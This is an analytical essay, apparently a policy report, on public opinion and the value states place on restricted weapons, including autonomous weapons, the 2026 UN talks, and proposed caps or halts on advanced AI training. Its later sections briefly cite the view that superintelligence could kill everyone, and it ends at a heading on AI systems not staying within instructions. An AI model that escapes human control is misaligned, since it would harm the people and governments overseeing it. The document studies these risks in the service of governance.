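Most of these studies compare nuclear weapons with a single conventional alternative, so they cannot show whether people feel differently about gas or cluster munitions. Allison and colleagues compared six weapons. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the US military was considering a strike on a factory making weapons for enemy warships.

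Four details of each strike varied at random: whether the factory was Chinese or Russian, which weapon the military would use, whether the chance of success was 65 or 95 per cent, and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each respondent rated twenty strikes from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one strike from each of ten pairs.

Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent increased a strike's rating by an average of 0.18 points across all six weapons. Replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered the rating by 0.91 points, about five times as much, when the odds of success and the death toll were the same.

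The table uses the researchers' regression results to compare each strike with a conventional strike that has a 65 per cent chance of success.

| Weapon | Rating at 65% chance of success | Rating at 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Conventional | 0 | +0.27 |
| Cluster munitions | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Chemical | −0.68 | −0.51 |
| Biological | −0.66 | −0.57 |
| Nuclear | −0.84 | −0.70 |

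Respondents disliked cluster munitions, but they rated a cluster strike with a 95 per cent chance of success almost exactly the same as a conventional strike with a 65 per cent chance. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent offset only a small part of their aversion.

When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65 per cent chance, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, emphasises that the strike most respondents preferred was seven times as likely to fail.

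Respondents also cared more about limiting deaths than about success. They were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65 per cent chance of success than one with a massive death toll and a 95 per cent chance.

The extra chance of success raised the rating of a conventional strike by 0.27 points, but that of a nuclear strike by only 0.15 and a biological one by 0.09. Allison and colleagues think that moral objections to these weapons make people discount their effectiveness. A simpler explanation is also possible. Nuclear strikes scored so low that many respondents had probably already given the lowest rating, which a slightly better or worse strike would not change. A massive death toll instead of "some" deaths also lowered the rating of a nuclear strike by less (0.30 points) than that of a conventional strike (0.72). (The article's text gives 0.415 for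 the nuclear strike, but in its regression table that is the difference between the two penalties.) Either explanation could account for both results.

Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking well. About 87 per cent of respondents expected China to respond to a conventional strike with a significant counterattack, and almost the same share expected this after a chemical strike. Respondents thought cluster strikes were the most likely to provoke a counterattack, yet approved of them far more than of chemical strikes. However, the survey did not measure how severe respondents expected the counterattack to be, and a nuclear response to a nuclear strike would be worse than a conventional response to a conventional strike.

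### Why the results clash

Press and colleagues found that most of the public's aversion to nuclear weapons disappeared when the weapons were more useful than conventional ones. Ten years later, Allison and colleagues found that most of it remained. The enemy may explain part of the difference, since Press and colleagues asked about al-Qaeda, which cannot respond with nuclear weapons, while Allison and colleagues asked about Russia and China, which can. Allison and colleagues also suggest that people are less willing to tolerate a nuclear strike when they see several alternatives, and earlier studies often offered one conventional alternative or none.

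If that is right, substitutes weaken support for a stigmatised weapon even when they work less well. The utility account predicts that people will reject a nuclear strike when an alternative works equally well, but not when the alternative is much more likely to fail.

Researchers also disagree about which weapon people dislike most. Allison and colleagues found that people disliked nuclear weapons most, slightly more than chemical and biological ones. A 2023 experiment led by the Czech political scientist Michal Smetana found that Americans objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they associate gas with "rogue" states. The gap was small in the newer experiment, so the order may depend on the wording. Both studies found a strong aversion to gas, but Allison and colleagues cite research from 2022 which concluded that many people who say they believe in the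 taboo on chemical weapons are insincere.

Most respondents' views on bans matched their views on strikes. More than two-thirds strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than one-third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. Military value cannot easily explain why the public treats gas and cluster shells so differently, because the researchers gave both weapons the same odds of success. However, respondents first read a short description of each weapon and may have assumed that gas causes worse suffering than the scenario mentioned.

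### Autonomous weapons

Once launched, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Unlike gas, they have no long history of prohibition, so any aversion to them must have another source.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40 per cent strongly, and 53 per cent supported the then-new campaign to ban them. Campaigners cite such figures because the laws of war refer to the "dictates of public conscience".

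Carpenter had not told her respondents what the weapons could do. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of her question and added scenarios in which autonomous weapons had greater military utility than the alternatives. Opposition weakened substantially. Carpenter disputed his method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz replied that context matters.

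Horowitz also argues that people's moral qualms fade if they learn that adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons, according to a student newspaper's report of a talk (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). Poland made a similar argument when it left the mine treaty.

The most detailed experiment is Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023). In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. A commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village and could send a drone with a human pilot or one that chose its own target. Some respondents read nothing about the risk of hitting civilians by mistake, some read that it was equal for both drones, and some read that it was higher for the piloted one.

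With no information about risk, 7 per cent of respondents preferred the autonomous drone. When the risks were equal, the odds of preferring it doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose another tenfold. Applying these ratios to the 7 per cent gives about 13 per cent support at equal risk and about 60 per cent when the autonomous drone was somewhat safer. These percentages are approximate because the regressions adjust for respondents' age, income and other characteristics. A still larger safety advantage made no significant difference, so some people refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer.

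The researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risks themselves. On average they put the chance of a mistake at 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the aversion to autonomous weapons therefore seems to come from a belief that they make more mistakes, although people who guessed that the risks were equal still tended to choose the human pilot. Other objections had less effect. Telling respondents that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not raise support, even though most people in a separate survey thought it harder to assign blame for an autonomous drone's mistakes. People who worried about human dignity were somewhat more opposed, but the evidence for this was limited.

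The experiment varied the danger to civilians but not the chance of destroying the camp. In the simple game, a more accurate autonomous weapon has a lower k and possibly a higher v. The result therefore shows that the stigma depends on accuracy, but it is weaker evidence on whether people would give up their objections for a military advantage. Horowitz's scenarios bear more directly on that question.

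*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that tested whether American attitudes toward autonomous weapons are unusual and whether people accept these weapons more readily against a terrorist group than against an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about the risk of mistakes affected people similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. A government faces less domestic opposition to using a weapon its public already accepts, so a ban that relies on public disapproval could constrain some countries more than others.

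### From survey answers to decisions in war

The public does not order strikes, so its views matter only if officials respond to them. Several experiments suggest that officials do. Allison and colleagues cite one in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing opinion data, and another in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. In an experiment by Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, public preferences affected how willing policymakers were to support using nuclear weapons. These studies do not show how officers weigh a weapon's stigma against its military advantage.

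Carpenter (2013), *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to these weapons than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. But a sample of 1,000 Americans would normally include only a handful of active-duty troops. Carpenter also asked about autonomous weapons in general, without describing a situation in which they would help win a battle.

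The respondents were judging imaginary wars, so none of them had a son at the front or feared losing. Allison and colleagues concede that people might care more about effectiveness after an attack on American territory. The military advantages in the surveys were also modest. A 95 per cent chance of success is about one and a half times a 65 per cent chance, whereas Holtzendorff expected unrestricted submarine warfare to more than double Britain's shipping losses. The experiment cannot show whether an advantage as large as the one he expected would overcome the aversion to gas or nuclear weapons.

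Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise fictitious scenarios for leaving out the political stakes of real decisions, so their experiment, run before the 2016 election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. The American decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 illustrates their point. A plurality of Democrats came to support it, while most Republicans opposed it. The shells' military usefulness and stigma were the same for both groups, but a Democratic president had decided to send them.

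## Autonomous weapons and the negotiations in Geneva

In the earlier cases, anyone judging a weapon's value already knew whether its ban had held. Hindsight cannot influence a current estimate of autonomous weapons' military value, because in November 2026 governments were still arguing over whether to write a binding rule at all. If perceived value decides what states will restrict, the states that expect to gain most from autonomy can be expected to refuse a binding rule, or to accept one only for uses they can do without.

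### What autonomy adds to a weapon

The best alternative to an autonomous weapon is usually the same weapon with a human operator, so autonomy adds value only by doing what the operator, or the communications link to the operator, cannot.

Speed is the clearest advantage of autonomous weapons. A warship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a machine can fire before a person understands the alarm. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, called autonomous weapons uniquely effective for tasks that need superhuman reactions or that a human could not survive.

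Autonomy also helps against jamming. The pilot of an ordinary drone steers it by radio, and an enemy can block the signal. A drone that finds and strikes its target by itself does not need that signal. Armies in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it is only a partial substitute for autonomy.

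A pilot normally flies one drone at a time. If drones chose their own targets, one soldier could launch dozens, and an army short of soldiers could hold more ground. Small armies valued mines for the same reason. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports a warning from the coalition Stop Killer Robots that autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to make and could multiply quickly.

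Autonomy also has military drawbacks. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director of international law, warned that a faster pace of attacks makes misjudgements more likely and endangers an army's own troops as well as civilians, according to HeadTopics' *UN-Verhandlungen über autonome Waffen*. Commanders have reason to distrust a weapon if they cannot predict what it will hit, just as the infantry at Ypres had reason to hesitate before following their own gas.

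### What the fighting has shown so far

Accounts conflict on how far armies have used autonomous weapons. In June 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* described them as "already a reality". In November, Kosmo's *Eindringliche UN-Warnung* reported that experts saw no proof of fully autonomous lethal weapons in any conflict, although Ukrainian and Russian drones were said to use AI widely for various tasks. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been deployed in a few instances but not on a large scale, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

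The disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about evidence. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention as autonomous, whether or not it uses AI, while "fully autonomous" suggests a more capable weapon. A drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved its last attack, and armies have little reason to say.

The value of autonomy is therefore still uncertain. None of these accounts compares the hit rates of autonomous and piloted drones, which would be needed to measure how much autonomy adds.

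There is better evidence that states believe autonomous weapons are useful. According to HeadTopics, diplomats told a German newspaper that the United States and Russia want to make full use of their technological lead in current conflicts, such as those with Iran and in Ukraine. Most of these diplomats represent the opposing side, so their view of American and Russian motives is not neutral.

Ukraine has perhaps the strongest reason to want autonomous weapons, since it faces a larger army and heavy jamming. Its forces still keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack, but Krone's *Großmächte torpedieren Regeln für Killerroboter* points out that this principle is not binding. Ukraine may hold back because it does not yet trust the machines to choose targets. If so, its restraint could end when the machines improve, much as restraint over exploding bullets ended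 when pilots found a use for them.

### Machines and people as targets

The ICRC wants to ban only those autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. In a working paper for the talks, ICRC (2026) proposes that armies use the rest only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military whatever they are doing. A lorry or a house becomes a target only because of how someone uses it, which is harder to identify with a sensor.

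This division roughly follows military value. Speed matters most against missiles, aircraft and other drones, which a human operator may be too slow to stop. These targets also do not look or move like civilians. An operator has more time to respond to a soldier on foot, who may be wounded, trying to surrender or hard to tell from a farmer. Autonomy is therefore less useful against people and leads to worse mistakes.

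Anti-personnel autonomy still has some military value, because an autonomous drone could attack soldiers where jamming cuts a piloted drone's signal. That value could rise in a long war on a jammed front, as the value of anti-personnel mines did for Russia's neighbours after 2022.

States dropped the 1868 limit on exploding bullets for use against equipment but partly kept it for use against people. This suggests both that such a division can work and how it may weaken. A drone that hunts armoured vehicles also harms the people inside, as did the exploding rounds that armies bought for use against equipment. The drone may need only new software to hunt soldiers on foot, and outsiders cannot see its software.

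### Whether blinding lasers are a precedent

In 1995 states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, and campaigners hoped states would do the same with autonomous weapons. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to the delegates in Geneva, set out the case. It relied partly on the Martens Clause, which has been in the laws of war since 1899 and protects people under the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch argued that blinding soldiers and letting machines decide whom to kill both offend these principles. It added that the laser ban had not held back lawful lasers, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons need not hold back self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones.

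Human Rights Watch's argument about proliferation bears most directly on military value. Participants in an ICRC meeting in 1991 expected rich countries to keep blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this expectation helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did. It expected autonomous weapons to spread in the same way, and quoted an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers predicted that the weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

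Crootof replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. She combined her list of traits that help a ban with Watts's, making twelve in all. She found that only one, the interest of campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, and that the other eleven were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. Armies were already using autonomous weapons, which could do things no other weapon could. When governments banned blinding lasers, they knew exactly what they were giving up and could use dazzlers instead. Crootof thought autonomous weapons were more like the crossbow and the submarine, which states had failed to ban.

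Her count of eleven to one makes the case look stronger than it is, because the traits overlap. A weapon that works well, has no substitute and is already in service will fail three of her tests, mainly because of its military value. But military value has predicted outcomes best in the earlier cases.

Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare" and that autonomous weapons might transform it, but argued that this potential made a ban more urgent. That gives states a reason to want a ban, but does not show that they would comply with one.

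The simple game gives the argument some support, however, if each side would lose about as much from the enemy's autonomous weapons as it would gain from its own. Suppose v and h are both 4, k is 1 and δ is 0.8. The net gain from breaking a ban is 3 and the threat of retaliation is 3.2, so the ban just holds. This assumes that the enemy notices every breach. If it notices only half, the threat falls to about 2.7 and the ban fails. Crootof expected breaches to be extremely hard to identify, because nobody can see autonomy from outside. Blinding lasers posed a similar problem, but states had little reason to break that ban.

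The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also doubt the precedent. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, although the weapons are different. A mine is an object that a state can count and destroy, while autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon.

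Crootof thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not prohibit them, and she supported a group of government experts to work out how.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the laser protocol, now has 128 parties. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for thirty days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

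The agreed text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirms that the existing laws of war apply to such systems. It requires enough control and human judgement to comply with those laws, and covers ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The ambassador summarised these points at a meeting a week later, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript of that meeting, titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

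The hardest part was describing which weapons count as autonomous. In den Bosch explained the group's understanding in a session that the United Nations transcribed. A weapon counts if it can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. A weapon sent against a particular formation that a commander has picked apparently does not count, but one sent to find any target of a certain type does.

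On this point the text improves on the laser protocol, which depends on what a weapon's designer intended. It also answers one of Crootof's 2015 objections, that states had no agreed way to tell autonomous weapons from those already in wide use. But the new text only describes the weapons without banning them. States may have accepted a broad description because it has no legal consequences yet.

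The experts reached consensus by leaving some topics out of the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the text no longer required the weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable, as every earlier draft had. It also thought the group had weakened the language on prohibitions. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States welcomed the result and said the group had needed more time on some of the missing topics, such as when states should review a weapon again after modifying it.

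Türkiye joined the consensus but attached conditions. In its view, the terms "control" and "human judgement" do not mean constant direct human control or create duties beyond existing law. It also holds that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### The votes in New York

While the experts in Geneva needed consensus, the United Nations General Assembly in New York could decide by vote. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how opinion has changed.

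| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, includes all member states and votes before the full Assembly does. The figures for the full Assembly come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

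The vote totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The first asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the second set up informal consultations. Human Rights Watch says the second did not start treaty talks because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The resolution of 29 October 2026 called for negotiations on rules.

The opponents also changed. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 text, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2026 the five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. Israel and North Korea had abstained in 2023. The United States had neither opposed the 2023 text nor abstained, accepting its request for a report but not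 the 2026 call to negotiate.

### The review conference

The parties to the weapons convention review it every five years. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide, again by consensus, what to do with the experts' text. Krone reported that 98 of the 128 parties favoured negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted a protocol within a year, while the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

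Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it wanted observers, including the European Union, to speak only at the end. No other delegation supported this demand, but decisions required consensus, so Russia's objection was enough. The delegates spent most of the week in closed informal talks and never carried out the planned review of the existing protocols, including the one on blinding lasers.

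A draft mandate seen by the news agency AFP would have started negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mainly restated how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and added rules where appropriate. An unnamed diplomat said only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations (HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

Early on Saturday 21 November the conference settled for a weaker mandate, under which the expert group will continue in 2027 and 2028 and will "elaborate" an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

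Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments fit because the parties now have a deadline and an agreed description of the weapons, but no commitment that any state will be bound by the result.

### The reasons states give

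The table sets out the main positions, as governments explained them in September or as the press reported them in November.

| State | Position on binding rules | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Non-binding rules can adapt faster, and existing law is enough |
| Russia | Opposed | Existing law applies fully, and each state should decide how to keep control |
| India | Opposed | Rules must not impede research or stigmatise new technology, and states face different threats |
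| Türkiye | Opposed | No duties beyond existing law, and no sharing of source code or training data |
| China | In favour "when conditions have matured" | Wants a mandate acceptable to all |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | In favour now | Technology is moving faster than the law |

No government in the table says that it opposes a treaty because the weapons would help it win. Russia came closest in September, when it spoke of the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons, but it meant that they could reduce the harm done in war. The Pentagon's lawyers had once made a similar argument, calling blinding lasers more humane than other weapons. India's wish to avoid stigmatizing autonomous weapons suggests that it expects to want them, because otherwise it would have little reason to protect their reputation.

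Until recently, disagreement over definitions was a common objection to a treaty. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) named the definition of these weapons and the meaning of human control as the main disagreements. The experts then settled on a description, but the opponents of a treaty did not change their minds, and the meaning of control remained in dispute. Thomas Küchenmeister of Stop Killer Robots argues that a soldier with only seconds to check a target proposed by AI has hardly any control, according to dpa-AFX's *Killerroboter*.

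Few of the objections concern verification, although Crootof thought it a serious obstacle. Türkiye's refusal to share source code comes closest, and it fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states avoid inspections that reveal too much. Verification may come up more often if states discuss a ban on possession. The laser protocol provides for no inspections, so a similar protocol on autonomous weapons would not force governments to disclose their software.

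The list of states that object also fits the utility account, though not perfectly. ZDFheute's *Verbot von Killerrobotern* notes that the opponents of a binding treaty include states with large or growing arms industries, such as the United States, Israel and Britain. But North Korea and Belarus are not leaders in military AI, and they may have voted with Russia out of loyalty. Russia's obstruction was partly a response to the European Union's criticism of its war in Ukraine. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suspected that other governments were hiding behind Russia. If he was right, the obstruction is better evidence of their views than of Russia's.

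Germany and France also have large arms industries, yet they have supported a binding protocol. Their proposal would ban only weapons completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot control, so the two countries would give up little under the ban. Even so, the German delegation made clear during the conference that it would accept less rather than block a consensus.

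Supporters of a treaty can also leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as the campaigners against mines did in 1997. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, as a possible forum. Singapore warned in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. The mine treaty is partly a counterexample. It achieved a great deal without China, Russia and the United States, but mainly among members that did not expect to need their mines.

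## Limits on advanced AI systems and their perceived strategic value

The negotiators in Geneva agreed on a description of the weapons they were discussing. Limits on AI in general are vaguer, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Governments then could not have kept such a promise, but they did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets.

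Governments could restrict a narrow use of AI, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They could also cap the scale at which developers train new models, or halt all work on more capable systems. Each limit would require governments to give up something different, so the value they see in AI as a whole does not determine which limits they could accept.

### What governments and developers say AI is worth

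The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. That day he made "super intelligence" the US government's preferred term for all AI, although researchers use it for systems far smarter than people. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that officials had sixty days to propose a definition of the term. In November Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

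China's 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping now speaks more of cooperation, and has called AI development a "symphony" of many countries and offered poorer ones access to open-source AI. But a country that is behind has reasons to favour sharing, whatever it thinks the technology is worth. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their enemies, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

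Leaders choose their words for effect, so what they are willing to give up for AI is better evidence of how much they value it. The United States gives up sales by refusing to let China buy its best AI chips. In November 2026 it also moved to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips in data centres abroad. The best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of them because it is building its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right, China is also making a real sacrifice for its position in AI, by forgoing better chips.

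In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Poland made much the same argument when it left the mine treaty, that restraint by one side does not protect it from rivals who carry on.

These statements and decisions predate any binding limit on AI, so such limits cannot have shaped them. But they show only AI's perceived value. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that armed forces' view of AI as "game-changing" could prevent restraint even where the hype exceeded their investment.

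### Keeping people in charge of major military decisions

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement appears in no written statement, according to VOA. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

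Governments give up the least military advantage when such a limit applies to nuclear launch decisions. A machine can still warn of an attack while a person decides whether to launch. Letting the machine decide would save time, but that time is worth little to a country whose submarines can strike back after a surprise attack, and a launch on a false alarm could lead to that country's destruction. In the simple game, v is small and k is very large, so each government should hold back whatever the other does. This matters because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, a rival probably could not observe a breach. The ban on blinding lasers is a fair comparison because it has also held without inspections. A country with a few vulnerable missiles might value the extra speed more.

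Speed is worth more in conventional war. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the Shenzhen agreement as Bessent described it. Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". His remark fits the utility account, because the two presidents seem to have given up something neither wanted.

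### Capping the scale of training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of licences, export controls and hardware controls that would prevent training runs above a fixed size, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

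One proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Limits on large-scale AI training would most closely resemble the naval tonnage limits of the 1920s, because such training requires thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

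| | Washington Treaty (1922) | Draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it caps | Size and total tonnage of large warships | Operations used to train a model |
| Shares | Unequal, set by ratio | The same limit for everyone |
| States needed | Five | The United States and China first, then nearly all |
| Checks | Declared dimensions, attachés, newspapers | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers |
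| Still allowed | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | Existing models and specialised AI, such as self-driving cars |
| End | From 1936, with two years' notice | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |

The comparison with battleship limits is weakest on the rate of technical progress. A 35,000-ton battleship of 1936 was better than one of 1922, but not by a factor of thousands. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their limit. If the trend continued, a developer could train an equally good model within the limit after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run small enough to escape monitoring could produce a model as good as one trained at the limit today.

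Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could reveal most violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how inspectors might check such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. A limit in FLOP is as clear as the old limit of 400 grammes, but lawyers could dispute what counts as research towards superintelligence, as they have long disputed which bullets expand "easily".

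A uniform cap also takes the most from the leader. The Washington Naval Treaty ratios left Britain and the United States ahead of Japan, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead. Britain offered a similar sacrifice in 1921 when it proposed abolishing submarines, but it had more to fear from them than any other country did. The American government does not describe AI as a particular threat to the United States.

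Verifying compliance would also require much more access than it did under the naval treaties. An attaché could count battleships from a distance, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals of this kind depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including chips that meter their own use. Inspections could also expose the commercial and military secrets held in data centres, which is the problem that Coe and Vaynman think prevents most arms control.

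### Halting more capable systems

The cap and the research ban in the draft treaty would together amount to a halt. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after researchers had a years-long record of success in making AI do what people intend. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

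A halt on developing more advanced AI would leave existing systems lawful, so the marginal value of the forbidden systems is whatever they would add to existing ones. Nobody knows how much that is, though officials who expect the AI race to have a single winner must think it is enormous.

That expectation also undermines the threat of retaliation. In the version of the simple game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a ban could hold at a fairly high v because each side feared the other's response. If the first country to break the ban wins for good, its rival cannot respond, and the ban fails once v exceeds k. Limits on battleships lasted partly because a rival could match an extra ship before it mattered.

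Whether a halt on advanced AI would last depends heavily on whether a lead in AI is decisive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that short looks like a limited advantage rather than a decisive one. But they also think that AI systems able to do AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or a few years. If governments believe this, a halt is harder to keep because cheating would bring a greater advantage, although they would also have more reason to want one.

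A halt would also need far more states than the naval treaties did. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They would bring in other states with security guarantees, access to computing power and, if necessary, sanctions. If a government continued anyway, they would allow members to disrupt its project. They admit that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

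### The argument from military value

Lena Trabucco, who studies law and military technology, writes for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The historical cases mostly support this claim. Norway's adherence to the mine treaty was the only one of the 21 cases coded earlier in which a rule on a weapon of high perceived value held.

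The cap on battleship numbers is a partial exception because it lasted about fourteen years. Trabucco's argument is therefore stronger against a halt than against a cap, and it barely applies to a rule on nuclear launches.

### If the systems do not stay within instructions

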